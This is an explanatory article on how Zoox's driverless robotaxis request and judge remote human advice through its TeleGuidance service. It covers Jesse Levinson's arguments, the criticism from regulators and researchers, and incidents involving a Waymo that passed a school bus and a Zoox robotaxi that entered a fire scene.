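# Jesse Levinson on remote human guidance of Zoox's driverless fleet

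## How a Zoox robotaxi asks a person for help

Zoox is an Amazon-owned American company that builds and operates robotaxis, driverless cars that passengers can hail. Its vehicle has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. It seats up to four riders in two facing rows and can travel in either direction without turning around. Zoox began charging passengers in Las Vegas in August 2026, according to Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026). It could do so because the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, had exempted the vehicle from parts of eight safety standards. The exemption lasts two years, to July 31, 2028 (NHTSA, 2026). In early December 2026, CFi.CN's *Zoox创始人：Robotaxi竞赛后发优势更显著* (2026), a Chinese financial news item, reported that Zoox had fewer than 100 vehicles in six markets, with paid rides only in Las Vegas.

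Jesse Levinson is Zoox's co-founder and chief technology officer (Hawkins, 2024, *Is Amazon’s robotaxi company trying to sidestep federal safety laws?*). Zoox's cars carry no driver, but people support them remotely through a service called TeleGuidance. The company calls these workers tacticians.

### Advice and control

An automated driving system is the onboard hardware and software that perceive the road, plan a path and control the vehicle. *The Zoox Safety Case Framework* (2026), Zoox's own account reprinted by CleanTechnica, divides the software into five functions: localisation (working out where the vehicle is), perception, prediction of what other road users will do, planning, and control. Together these perform the dynamic driving task, the moment-to-moment work of steering, braking, watching the road and responding to it. When the system cannot continue, it should bring the vehicle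 to a minimal risk condition by itself, meaning a stable stopped state, for example at the side of the road.

In remote driving, a person outside the vehicle directly controls its steering, braking or speed. In remote assistance, the person only sends information or advice, and the vehicle keeps control of all three. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry body, issued a best practice on remote assistance in 2023, according to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), a letter from the driverless truck company Aurora. Under that best practice, the remote worker may inform or advise but may not perform the dynamic driving task, and the automated driving system alone determines how to carry out a suggestion safely.

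The distinction between driving a car remotely and advising it matters partly because of latency, the delay in sending information between the vehicle and the remote worker. A remote driver who sees a pedestrian late will brake late. If the worker only gives advice, the delay may make that advice out of date, but the car still does its own braking.

Zoox presents TeleGuidance as remote assistance, but the company's operations include a narrow exception for remote driving. When NHTSA (2025) allowed Zoox to give demonstration rides without fares, it permitted remote driving only for vehicle recovery, repositioning and other short field operations, which Zoox calls "Rovebot operation". It also required Zoox to have field staff ready to go to any vehicle and take control of it this way. The vehicles have no steering wheel, so nobody can climb in and drive them away. That permission expired on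 August 4, 2026, days after the exemption for paid service took effect.

### One request, from alert to reply

Much of the public information about the procedure comes from a Senate inquiry. In February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey wrote to seven companies about the remote workers who assist their vehicles, according to his office. Zoox's answer, dated March 3, came from its general counsel, Christopher Nalevanko, not from Levinson.

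Nalevanko wrote that the vehicle's automated driving system notifies TeleGuidance only when it needs additional input. He did not list the situations that prompt a request or explain what level of uncertainty triggers one. For automated vehicles in general, the usual reasons are weather that degrades the sensors, an animal in the lane, or an obstruction that a car can pass only by crossing a solid line.

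NextDraft's *Me and My RC* quotes an example from the *New York Times* in September 2024. A Zoox robotaxi comes to a construction zone it has not seen before, and a technician in the command centre receives an alert, a short message in a small coloured window at the side of the screen. The technician uses the mouse to draw a line across the screen, and the car receives the line as a new route around the construction.

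After the quotation, NextDraft reasonably asked whether this makes the robotaxi a remote control car. By Zoox's account it doesn't, because the line is a proposal rather than a steering command, and the onboard software still drives the car along it. The software sets the speed, keeps its distance from the cones, and brakes if a road worker steps out.

The tactician has to understand the scene to make a useful proposal. According to Nalevanko, the tacticians' tool lets them see what the automated driving system sees and hears, and what it plans to do. The planned path could reveal something a camera picture alone would not, such as that the software plans to wait behind a parked lorry as though it were queuing in traffic. Sound may also help, for instance when a siren is coming from outside the cameras' view.

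Nalevanko's examples of a reply were assessing the scene and suggesting a path for the robotaxi to follow. In its safety case of August 2026, which CleanTechnica reprinted, Zoox mentioned approving or suggesting an alternate route. Approving a route is the lighter task because the route has already been proposed. MITRE (2025), a non-profit research organisation, sorted the interactions between remote assistants and automated vehicles into approval, input and request, and Zoox's examples seem to fit the first two. MITRE also distinguished systems that assign vehicles to particular workers from those that place requests in a queue. Nalevanko did not say which Zoox uses.

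Once the reply arrives, the automated driving system determines whether to act on it, and then how. For example, the software might accept that the left-hand lane is the way past the roadworks but wait for an oncoming bus to pass before moving into it. Nalevanko also wrote that the vehicle would not act on guidance that conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk.

Nalevanko said that if no reply comes, the automated driving system can still operate fully without a connection to TeleGuidance and can reach a minimal risk condition by itself, for example through an automated pullover. Tacticians therefore do not have to respond in real time to prevent a collision. He did not say how long a vehicle waits for a reply.

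A robotaxi that has stopped safely may still block traffic. In 2025, NHTSA told Zoox to report, within five business days, any case in which a vehicle stood in a travel lane for more than two minutes and could not proceed without outside assistance. Zoox also had to list each month every loss of connection longer than 15 seconds and every attempt to manoeuvre into a minimal risk condition. Fortune (2025) reported that Zoox's chief executive, Aicha Evans, has said a stuck robotaxi may need a tow if remote assistance cannot help. Zoox's *Law Enforcement Interaction Plan* (2025), a manual for police and firefighters, recommends a flatbed truck and asks crews to telephone first to confirm that the car has stopped safely and that its autonomous mode is off.

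Zoox's chronology for NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) describes an empty robotaxi that met heavy smoke on June 20, 2026. The smoke hid an active fire scene that nobody had coned off. The vehicle entered the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It then reversed under a tactician's guidance, and first responders afterward put cones across two of the three through-lanes. Zoox reported no injuries, called it the only event of its kind, and updated the software on all 105 vehicles concerned. The tactician helped the car get out, but only became involved after it had driven in. It is unclear from the chronology whether the vehicle requested help or the tactician stepped in first.

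### Monitoring without being "in the loop"

Nalevanko wrote in his letter that TeleGuidance "monitors the robotaxis in our fleet", and in the next sentence that tacticians are not "in the loop" until they receive a request. These statements look hard to reconcile. He also referred Markey to public resources, including a Zoox journal post called "Humans in the loop", but the post does not clarify the phrase.

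Both sentences can be true because monitoring a fleet is different from being in the loop. Monitoring means watching the vehicles and being on duty in case something happens. In engineering usage, a person is in the loop when the machine's next action depends on that person's input. A tactician who watches a robotaxi drive down an ordinary street is monitoring it, but the robotaxi would drive the same way if the tactician looked elsewhere. Once the robotaxi has stopped at the roadworks and sent its alert, its next action may depend on the tactician's answer, and the tactician is then in the loop. An older Zoox job advert fits this reading, since it listed both monitoring vehicle operations and responding to "critical mission needs" among the duties of a "TeleOps Tactician".

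Under the 2025 permission, Zoox could run its vehicles only while a trained remote assistant was on duty, attentive at all times and ready to make each vehicle stop, remain stopped or pull over. NHTSA did not limit this to cases where the vehicle asks for help, which would have made the safeguard of little use. So Nalevanko's second sentence describes advice about routes better than it describes stopping. Telling a car to pull over still differs from remote driving if the car does the steering and braking, but the person decides that it should stop.

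Police and firefighters can also bring in a remote worker. According to Zoox's manual for them, a remote operator can switch off autonomous mode, open the doors, and talk with people outside over two-way audio. The operator can also play recorded messages, such as a warning that the vehicle is about to move. A firefighter can start any of this with a phone call. Zoox uses the broader term "remote operators" in the manual, so some of these workers may not be tacticians.

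### The centres and the people in them

All TeleGuidance tacticians work in the United States, Nalevanko told Markey. NHTSA has since made it a condition of the paid service that all of Zoox's remote operators be in the country, according to a Reuters report carried by Carrier Management (2026). Zoox runs several centres so that one can take over if another has to stop work, and Nalevanko gave the example of a fire drill. The company tracks how busy the tacticians are across the centres in real time. If they are overstretched, it can bring in more tacticians, transfer sessions to another centre, or reduce the number of robotaxis available.

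Markey had asked for the location of each centre and the number of staff there. Aurora named its two sites, in Texas and Pennsylvania. Nalevanko wrote only that Zoox had "multiple" centres, and gave no headcount or ratio of tacticians to vehicles. A Zoox job advert, *Manager / Senior Manager, Command & Control Operations*, places a post in "Fusion Center" operations in Foster City, California, or Las Vegas. The three Fusion Center teams give vehicles "real-time remote human context" and look after riders. The advert is only weak evidence of where tacticians work, because the post is for a manager.

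Applicants for the tactician job need a valid driver's licence, even though they never drive the robotaxi, and Zoox checks their motor vehicle records before it considers them. They must also pass a background check and a drug screening, and show strong computer and communication skills. Zoox forbids tacticians to work under the influence of alcohol or drugs and dismisses those who do.

Zoox trains tacticians to the requirements of California's motor vehicle department and in line with the recommendations of SAE International, the engineering society whose definitions NHTSA uses for these terms. The 2025 permission added training on passenger safety and emergency response. Zoox gives tacticians further training when it updates their tools or expands the area where the cars operate. The company tests and audits their work, and supervisors watch them live and give immediate feedback. Another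 Zoox advert, *Team Lead, TeleOperations*, describes team leads who work alongside the tacticians every day, with the advertised shift running from about 3:30 p.m. to midnight. When discussing fatigue, Nalevanko mentioned regular breaks and lunch periods but no shift length, whereas Aurora disclosed 12-hour shifts and a fatigue programme with its own reporting process.

Zoox records every input a tactician makes so that it can review the session later. It also told Markey that its crash reports to NHTSA would show, where applicable, whether TeleGuidance played a role, and that it does not ask the agency to keep their narrative sections confidential.

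The car and the centre communicate over a private wireless network that only authorised Zoox devices can reach. Zoox encrypts the data in both directions. Only pre-approved people can log in, and they must use multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity on top of a password). Tacticians have no access to riders' personal information. They may not take sensitive or proprietary information out of the centre or store it on their own devices.

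The basic method seems to have changed little since the *Times* described it. In 2024 a technician answered an alert by drawing a route, and in August 2026 Zoox still described tacticians as approving or suggesting one. The tools do change, as the extra training shows, but neither Nalevanko's letter nor the safety case lists specific revisions. According to the safety case text in CleanTechnica, revisions come from Zoox's engineers analysing how a session could go wrong, then using those scenarios to design the tactician's screen and to train and test the people who use it. Zoox also estimates how often a tactician will make a mistake or a tool will malfunction. The Next Web's *Zoox has shown its safety workings* (2026) noted that Zoox counts this risk in the same figure as the risk from the driving software.

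## Levinson's case for advice without remote control

Levinson has argued that a robotaxi must be able to avoid collisions without outside help, and that remote workers can then advise it when it is unsure how to continue. The idea that the car should protect itself goes back at least to May 2017, when he gave a talk at Stanford University with his co-founder Tim Kentley-Klay, then Zoox's chief executive. When an audience member asked how they would deal with cyberattacks, one of the founders said that Zoox would use strong encryption and was also designing the car so that nobody could make it do something dangerous over the network. He said that all the sensing and computation happened on board, and that the vehicle would "refuse to obey any type of a dangerous command". The transcript, Stanford eCorner's *Self-Driving Cars for Everyone* (2017), doesn't identify which founder answered.

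Levinson was talking about hackers, not Zoox's own staff. The same design could also protect the car from a tactician's mistake, if the software checks every instruction regardless of who sent it. Levinson didn't draw that conclusion or explain how the car would recognise a dangerous command.

One of the founders also told the Stanford audience that Zoox was not relying on cars or roads to broadcast information to each other. Even if every car did this, cyclists and pedestrians would not, so the vehicle would still have to detect and interpret its surroundings.

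Levinson spoke directly about remote workers in October 2021, in a conversation with Russell Kaplan of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data for AI systems. Kaplan asked whether Zoox had found any shortcuts. "Probably the best shortcut is teleoperation," Levinson answered, according to the transcript, Scale AI's *The Challenges of Full-Stack AV Development With Jesse Levinson of Zoox* (2021). People often use "teleoperation" to include remote driving, but he described remote assistance: a person in a command centre looks at the sensor data and helps the vehicle through a confusing situation. His argument went roughly like this:

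1. Software that could deal with absolutely everything on the road would be close to general AI, which Levinson expected to take decades.
2. The car must avoid collisions without remote help, because networks fail, signals take time to arrive, and people stop paying attention.
3. A car that can avoid collisions may still, once in a large number of miles, not know what to do. That is acceptable.
4. A person who looks at the sensor data can help the car get through such a situation.
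5. The car needs help so rarely that one person can support many vehicles, and that number will grow as the software improves.

Zoox can therefore put its cars on the road before the software understands every situation, provided they can already avoid collisions. This argument requires only that the software still gets confused sometimes, as Zoox's use of tacticians in 2026 suggests it does. It doesn't depend on the forecast about general AI, which could well be wrong.

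Earlier in the conversation, Levinson said that robotaxi developers "can't take any shortcuts". He seems to have meant shortcuts in safety, whereas remote help lets Zoox put off solving some of the rare situations in which a safe car gets stuck. That approach works only if the car can keep itself safe.

### Why the car should be safe by itself

Levinson told Kaplan that deciding when a robotaxi is safe enough was perhaps the problem he had thought about most over the previous three or four years. Zoox relied on good engineering practice and a numerical estimate of how often the car would crash.

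The engineering practice came from fields such as carmaking, aviation and medical robotics. Under ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, dangerous hardware and electronic failures should be rare, and the system should detect a failure and respond safely. Engineers also write down what each part must do and check that it does it. Levinson conceded that this was not enough, because a company could follow every recommended practice and still build a car that was less safe than a human driver. He also noted that ISO 26262 barely covers what happens when a computer vision algorithm fails or the software can't predict what another road user will do. A newer standard, Safety of the Intended Functionality, is meant to fill that gap.

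Zoox used its simulations and recordings of real drives to estimate how many miles the car could travel between collisions, between injuries and between deaths. It did this for every version of the software, together with the hardware and the car's operating conditions. Levinson said Zoox would not put the cars on public roads without a driver until the numbers were good enough. He called the thresholds strict but did not disclose them, and he acknowledged that the cars would still have some collisions.

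A recording alone is a limited test of new software, because the other cars in it move as they did on the day even if the new version pulls away a second earlier. Zoox therefore starts a simulation from a chosen moment in the recording and gives the other road users simple planning software, so they can react to the robotaxi.

Levinson didn't mention remote workers in any of this. They came up only about fifteen minutes later, when Kaplan asked about shortcuts. The omission fits Levinson's view that the car shouldn't need them to avoid a crash, but he also said he hadn't shared all the detail, so the estimate may have included them even then. Zoox's 2026 safety case does include tacticians' mistakes in the overall risk. This makes sense because bad advice could make a car less safe even if it is safe without any. Levinson did not discuss that possibility with Kaplan.

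He has repeatedly talked about measuring safety before launch. In a 2021 interview with GeekWire, he said the car had to be "unambiguously and quantifiably significantly safer than humans" before Zoox released it. At TechCrunch Disrupt in October 2024, he announced that Zoox had "achieved that internal safety readiness", according to Slashdot's *Zoox Custom Robotaxis Are Finally Coming To San Francisco, Las Vegas*. In June 2025, he told an audience at the Society for Science that the safety case had been the biggest technical challenge. He said Zoox had to make the car safer than a human driver and then prove it, according to CEOInterviews' *Jesse Levinson on autonomous vehicle safety*.

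### The system that checks the main one

Levinson told Kaplan that Zoox also had a simpler system on board to catch mistakes by its main driving software. The main software combines the raw data from the cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) before it interprets the scene, a method called early fusion. This gives it the most information, but Levinson warned that an early fusion algorithm might occasionally make "a really bad mistake", and that nobody could rule this out without billions of miles of driving or an almost perfect simulator.

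The simpler system relies more on late fusion, which means interpreting each sensor's data separately and then comparing the results. It builds a basic model of where objects are around the car. Levinson said this model might not be good enough to drive smoothly in every situation, but it could check that the car was not about to run into something. The system takes no action most of the time, but because it is simpler, it reacts faster and can run on more dependable hardware.

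If a trailer has overturned in the road and the main software has never encountered one from below, it might misidentify the object. The simpler system doesn't need to identify it, only to detect that something solid is in the way. Levinson gave a real example of this from San Francisco. When Zoox's cars first encountered pedicabs there, the software was bad at predicting how they would move, but radar and lidar still detected them.

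Using several kinds of sensor also makes it easier to show that the car is safe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cameras and the lidar each miss an obstacle once in 10,000 encounters. If the misses are unrelated, both will miss the same obstacle only once in 100 million encounters. Levinson acknowledged that the sensors are not completely independent, so the real benefit is smaller than this calculation suggests. Thick smoke, for instance, can interfere with both cameras and lidar.

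Zoox seems to have kept this general approach. In a 2025 summary by CEOInterviews, Levinson described it as a hybrid of neural networks, direct measurement of three-dimensional structure and explicit safety rules. He contrasted it with relying only on end-to-end learning, in which a single trained model turns sensor data into driving decisions.

### A way to finish the trip

Levinson described the simpler on-board system as "a safety net". He called remote help a shortcut, and he seems never to have called it a safety layer in a published statement. In the Scale AI conversation, he treated remote help as a way to get the car moving again when it was unsure about a situation "semantically", meaning that it could see the objects but didn't understand the scene.

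A double-parked delivery van is an example of such a problem, although Levinson used it to show what the car could learn to handle alone. The car can measure exactly where the van is, but it also has to work out whether the van is waiting in traffic or has stopped for a delivery. Waiting behind it is usually safe but could delay the passengers for a long time. Driving around it may mean crossing a double yellow line into the oncoming lane.

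Levinson said Zoox had expected driving around parked vehicles to be very hard. Its first solution could only go around one vehicle, using a particular type of path, and worked 80 to 90% of the time. The engineers realised that they couldn't write a separate program for two parked vehicles, then three, then three with oncoming traffic, so they developed what Zoox calls unstructured motion, in which the software searches the available space for a path while trying to follow the rules of the road. Levinson thought the car could probably now do this better than people.

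As the software learns to handle more of these cases, each remote worker should be able to support more cars. Levinson expected the cars to need some human help for a very long time. He didn't think they had to become fully independent, because the alternative was one driver for every vehicle. The ratio of workers to cars matters more as a fleet grows. According to CFi.CN, Levinson said in December 2026 that a robotaxi company needs thousands of vehicles to make a profit.

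Levinson's distinction between avoiding collisions and finishing trips is useful, but some situations involve both, because understanding a scene can matter for safety too. A clear stretch of road may be part of an emergency scene, as it was when a Zoox robotaxi drove into one in June 2026. A system that only detects solid objects could miss the hazard. NHTSA's 2025 permission for demonstration rides also gave remote workers a safety role by requiring Zoox to keep someone on duty who could make a car stop.

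Levinson explained remote help to Kaplan in less than two minutes, almost five years before Zoox began charging for rides. Other comments from him on the subject are hard to find. He didn't mention it in the GeekWire interview, and neither of Fortune's reports on his December 2025 appearance at its Brainstorm AI conference includes a remark about it. In August 2026, Axios' *Zoox's big bet on robotaxis starts in Las Vegas* quoted him on a different subject, the advantages of building both the car and its software.

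Levinson also gave several podcast interviews, but the published descriptions of Autonocast's *Summer Catch-Up and Jesse Levinson of Zoox* (2019), a second Autonocast interview (2020), and The Robot Brains Podcast's *Jesse Levinson of Zoox* (2023) do not mention remote help. The descriptions are short, and the 2023 episode runs for an hour, so he may well have discussed it. Other people at Zoox have since talked about TeleGuidance, including an employee named Marc in a podcast listed by Brapodd, but their words are not evidence of Levinson's own view.

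### The argument over the steering wheel

Zoox's engineers disagreed about whether the car should let a person on board take over. At the HumanX conference in March 2025, Levinson recalled that "a lot of really good engineers" had wanted to include a steering wheel and pedals until Zoox could show that people rarely needed to switch off the self-driving system and drive manually. Levinson described this as "a little bit of a comfort blanket", according to PYMNTS's *Zoox CTO*.

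The engineers had a reasonable case. With a steering wheel, Zoox could have gathered evidence on public roads before giving up a familiar backup. Staff could also have climbed into a stuck car and driven it away, as Mathews (2024) pointed out in *Inside the secretive design studio of Amazon’s robo-taxi company Zoox*. Other companies were more cautious. Waymo had tried designs without a steering wheel but first deployed cars with one. General Motors shelved the Origin, a robotaxi planned by its Cruise subsidiary, because it preferred not to take the risk, according to its chief executive, Mary Barra.

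Zoox left out the steering wheel partly to set itself apart from carmakers that call their vehicles autonomous but sell driver assistance, PYMNTS reported. One of its founders had also argued at Stanford in 2017 that omitting the wheel, instrument panel and side mirrors would save on parts and let Zoox design the car around its sensors. Levinson made a similar design argument in December 2025, saying that carmakers had spent a century making every choice for human drivers (Gerut, 2025, *Amazon robotaxi service Zoox to start charging for rides in 2026*).

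His remarks about Tesla at TechCrunch Disrupt in 2024 suggest a further reason to be wary of a human backup. He contrasted "a driver assistance system that drives most of the time" with one so reliable "that you don't need a person in it", EVMagz reported. With driver assistance, the person must take over when the system fails. Levinson owned a Tesla and sometimes used its Full Self-Driving mode, which requires constant supervision and which he found "a bit stressful", according to the headline of Business Insider's *Tesla's self-driving mode is 'a bit stressful' to use* (2024). He also warned that Tesla's system could lull people into a "false sense of complacency".

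This resembles the concern about human attention he raised with Kaplan in 2021. Someone who has watched a car drive well for an hour, whether from behind the steering wheel or in an operations centre, may not be ready when it suddenly makes a mistake. If Zoox can't count on that person to prevent a collision, the car has to do it. The tactician can then work on problems that leave time to think.

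Levinson was talking about a person inside the car, so his distinction doesn't rule out people elsewhere. A robotaxi can get a route around roadworks from a tactician without needing anyone on board. But if the tactician had to be ready to prevent a crash at any moment, the car would have much the same weakness as the driver assistance he was criticising. At HumanX he said that a car with no driver has to work 99.9% of the time, then added "a lot of nines".

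The federal exemption that lets Zoox charge fares was the first for a purpose-built robotaxi without a steering wheel. It covers up to 2,500 cars a year, according to Popa (2026), in *Zoox wins first US approval to charge for no-wheel robotaxi rides*. Zoox was therefore able to launch a paid service without the wheel, though leaving it out made stuck cars harder to rescue.

### When advice is not enough

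Zoox has to tow a stuck car if remote assistance fails. Its chief executive, Aicha Evans, called this "the worst case scenario" at Fortune's Brainstorm Tech conference on July 16, 2024, and said such cases were "very rare", Mathews reported. Evans said Zoox could remotely "give commands to the vehicle", for example to pull over or drive itself somewhere. The car does its own driving in both examples, although "commands" sounds stronger than advice.

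Zoox has tried to make the car less likely to get stranded. One of the founders told the Stanford audience that if someone deliberately stood in front of the car, it could swap its front and rear lights and drive off in the other direction. Levinson said in 2025 that Zoox had borrowed the idea of backup systems from aviation, where a plane can still land after an engine fails. He also argued that the car's long battery life made passengers more likely to reach their destination if a component malfunctioned, according to Rogelberg (2025) in *Amazon’s ride-hailing exec wants to ‘move people around’ in robotaxis*.

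Zoox cannot operate in some difficult conditions until its technology improves. Evans gave the example of snow, which can make roads look different from the maps the car uses. She said no robotaxi company had solved this yet and that it would take "some additional innovation", according to Mathews (2024), in *Zoox CEO says robotaxis are still several years away*. She did not suggest that remote workers could make up for the missing technology.

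According to Zoox's manual for emergency crews (2025), a tow truck has to move the robotaxi, which weighs 5,842 pounds (2,650 kilograms). A steering wheel wouldn't help much if the motors had failed, but it would help if the car worked and the software rejected every route the tactician suggested. Because the software can reject bad advice, it can also reject good advice, and then someone has to go out to the car.

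## Whether the vehicle can safely judge the advice it gets

Zoox's defence of remote advice depends on the car rejecting bad suggestions. Zoox's general counsel, Nalevanko, accepted in his March 2026 letter to Senator Markey that a tactician might be working from out-of-date pictures or sound. He wrote that even then, the robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". He also said that tacticians did not have to respond in real time to prevent a collision.

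This is Nalevanko's claim, not Levinson's, although one of the founders said in 2017 that the car would refuse dangerous commands.

Other companies gave Markey similar assurances in their letters. May Mobility wrote that its software must approve every suggestion and can reject, adjust or delay it. Waymo wrote that its cars keep checking the advice in case the scene has changed.

### The critics' case

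Philip Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety at Carnegie Mellon University for more than 25 years, called the safety case for remote assistance "fundamentally broken" in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*. He listed some decisions a remote worker might have to make: what a person directing traffic means by a hand gesture, whether a shape in the road is a pedestrian or a trick of the light, or whether a car can move after a crash that may have involved someone on foot. Koopman considers these life-and-death driving decisions because they can hurt someone, even though the person making them has no steering wheel.

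The companies' usual answer is that the computer is driving, so the computer is responsible for safety. Koopman thinks this could leave nobody accountable. He cited Oklahoma, where state law treats the computer as responsible for breaking traffic rules. If a remote worker in another country told a car to go and it killed a pedestrian, he argued, neither the worker nor anyone else would be liable. He later warned in *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI* that existing laws might let both the designer and the operator of a robotaxi escape responsibility in this way. In *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants?*, he also called the companies' letters to Markey "really problematic" because they imply that remote workers have no responsibility for safety.

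Koopman would prefer to hold the manufacturer responsible for negligent driving whenever the computer is in charge, including when it accepts bad advice. He thinks that if the computer can't handle a situation, it should hand over completely to a qualified human driver. He strongly opposes holding the remote assistant responsible, who would then be there mainly to take the blame for the machine's failure.

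Some of Koopman's concerns apply less to Zoox than to other companies. He worries that competition will push companies towards cheap, poorly trained workers abroad, and he wants states to require driving licences, defined training and a record of who handled each session. Zoox's tacticians are licensed drivers based in the United States, and the company trains them and logs their inputs. Zoox also builds, owns and operates its cars, so it can't easily blame a separate manufacturer or operator. But a careful, well-trained tactician can still misread a scene. In the safety case that CleanTechnica reprinted, Zoox described the robotaxi itself as "fully responsible for all driving decisions", the kind of language Koopman objects to.

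Senator Edward J. Markey's staff reached a similar view in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, which the senator released on March 31, 2026, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). They argued that remote workers "meaningfully influence" how the cars behave even if they never drive them. The companies had explained that a car will often pull over if it can't reach a remote worker in time. Markey's staff took this to mean that the car relied on the worker to get through dangerous or uncertain situations.

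A car that pulls over has failed to finish its trip, but it may have stopped safely, and Levinson drew this distinction in 2021. Markey's staff had a stronger argument when they pointed out that the companies assume the car can always reach a safe stop without help. A car that can't determine how to proceed in the middle of a junction may have nowhere safe to stop.

In a letter to NHTSA, Markey called remote workers an important backup but warned that, without proper oversight, they could introduce new risks.

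### What the car can check

Suppose a tactician draws a route that runs through a parked lorry. The robotaxi's sensors should detect the lorry, and the planning software should reject the route or go around. If the planner makes a mistake, a separate on-board check like the one Levinson described in 2021 can still intervene, according to CleanTechnica. A route suggested by a tactician would presumably go through the same check. Nalevanko's claim is plausible here, and should also hold if a cyclist enters the lane after the tactician has replied.

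The check could still fail. Koopman noted that a Cruise robotaxi hit a city bus even though its lidar had detected the bus, apparently because the camera-based part of the software overrode the lidar. Zoox's separate system should make such a failure less likely, but the safety case gives no figure for how often the system misses something.

The claim is much weaker when the car has requested help because it can't interpret the scene. *Teleassist* (2019), an early explanation of remote assistance by the driverless truck company Aurora, describes a traffic guard waving vehicles towards an unexpected detour. The vehicle can't interpret the gesture, so it stops and alerts a specialist, who tells it to take the other street. The planning software then determines whether the vehicle can do this safely.

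If the specialist has misread the guard, who was holding traffic back from that street, the software may find nothing wrong with the route because the street looks empty. The vehicle can only reject advice that conflicts with what it understands. It can check whether it is about to hit something, but it can't check what the guard meant, because that was what it needed help with.

One reader replied to Koopman that the car should still be able to brake hard if necessary. On this view, a remote worker can override the rules for comfortable driving but not the basic rules against collisions. This would help, since a wrong answer would then cause a crash only if the car also failed to avoid one. But a car can cause harm without hitting anyone. In January 2024, a Waymo robotaxi drove through a red light after a remote worker gave it an incorrect command. Koopman wrote that a moped rider with a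 green light fell and slid, presumably in reaction to the car. There were no reports of injuries.

### The school bus in Austin

Two years later, another wrong answer sent a Waymo past a stopped school bus in Austin, Texas, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). This is a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

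On the morning of January 12, 2026, a school bus was picking up students with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way stopped and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. There was no crash.

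Drivers have to stop for school buses because a child might run out too late for them to brake. By accepting the wrong answer, the car took that risk, though it would presumably have braked for a child it could see in the road.

Markey's office said the incident cast doubt on the companies' assurances that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. It asked whether the assistant had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered an out-of-date picture. Neither explanation seems likely. The Waymo assistants without US licences work overseas, and this one was in Michigan. At least one other car passed the bus between the question and the answer, so a delay of a fraction of a second probably wouldn't have hidden the signals. The assistant may have misread the scene.

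The NTSB has not yet determined the cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. Remote advice was not the only weakness, since Waymo had recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 to update their software after earlier school bus incidents.

A Zoox robotaxi might not have made the same mistake, because Zoox has different software and, in its published examples, tacticians approve or suggest routes rather than answer yes-or-no questions. Zoox could also program its cars to stay behind or opposite a stopped school bus whatever a tactician advises. But one of Nalevanko's examples of help was "assessing the scene", which could include a question like Waymo's, and approving a route past the bus would have much the same effect as answering "No". Neither his letter nor the safety case explains how the robotaxi would catch such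 a mistake.

### How much the delay matters

Zoox told Markey's staff on March 29, 2026, that its worst-case latency was 333 milliseconds, according to Markey's office. The staff thought this might be too slow for useful guidance in a dangerous situation. They cited a 2019 paper by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues as suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous.

At 25 mph, a car travels about 12 feet (3.7 metres) in 333 milliseconds, roughly the length of a small car, and 11 feet (3.4 metres) in 300 milliseconds. It isn't clear whether Zoox's figure is for one direction or the round trip. If it is for one direction, a picture could take 333 milliseconds to reach the tactician and the reply could take just as long. The car would travel about 24 feet (7.4 metres) in that time.

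The distance the car travels during the delay matters a great deal to a remote driver, who is steering based on where the car used to be, but it matters less to a tactician because the car does its own braking. The 300-millisecond figure therefore can't serve as a safety limit for advice, and Markey's staff acknowledged that no research or federal standard had established one.

For advice, the time a person takes to answer usually matters more than the network delay. In its letter to Markey, Waymo reported a median one-way latency of 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 milliseconds to those abroad, but said the whole process, from request to reply, took a matter of seconds on average. If a reply takes five seconds, a car moving at 25 mph will travel 183 feet (56 metres) before it arrives. Even if the robotaxi has stopped to wait, the traffic around it will have moved.

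Zoox says the car checks the advice against what it sees when the advice arrives. This works for an oncoming bus, which the car can detect. It works less well if the traffic guard waves the car forward and then raises a hand to stop it while the tactician's reply is on its way, because the car may not understand the second gesture either. A faster connection would help only slightly, since most of the delay comes from the person looking and deciding.

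Delay is only one disadvantage of working remotely. When Aurora argued against remote driving in 2019, it also mentioned blind spots, poor resolution and distorted video, which could mislead someone giving advice just as easily. In March 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey's office announced that he would introduce legislation on latency, where remote workers are located, what qualifications they need and what companies must report.

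### The fire scene in Las Vegas

In June 2026, a Zoox robotaxi drove into a smoke-covered fire scene and then reversed with a tactician's help. The incident raises the further problem that a car may not detect that it needs advice.

Neither Zoox's first recall report to NHTSA, dated July 8, nor the amended report it sent on July 16 mentions any request for help before the car went in. Both first mention the tactician when the car is reversing. The car may have requested help earlier, but the defect Zoox described makes that seem unlikely. The software might "not detect and respond to heavy smoke", and NHTSA (2026) warned that it could therefore let the car enter an area of low visibility. If the software didn't recognise the smoke as a problem, it probably had no reason to contact a tactician.

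A person looking at the same camera image might have recognised the smoke immediately, even without seeing through it. But under the procedure Nalevanko described, tacticians are not "in the loop" until the car sends a request, and a car that misreads a scene with high confidence won't send one. In slides on remote assistance, Koopman (2026) listed detecting unusual, high-consequence cases among the main challenges, along with keeping the car safe while it waits for help.

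After a Cruise robotaxi struck a pedestrian in San Francisco, it alerted the company's remote centre but misdiagnosed the crash. It began pulling over before anyone replied, and dragged the pedestrian, who was trapped underneath (Koopman).

Monitoring might have helped in Las Vegas, where a tactician who saw the smoke in time could have told the car to stop. When NHTSA permitted Zoox's demonstration rides in 2025, it noted Zoox's assurance that tacticians would monitor the operation "to ensure passenger and vehicle safety". That permission still applied in June 2026, but Zoox doesn't say in its reports whether anyone was watching that car or tried to intervene. Levinson's concern about people losing attention also applies to tacticians, since one watching several cars could easily miss such a moment.

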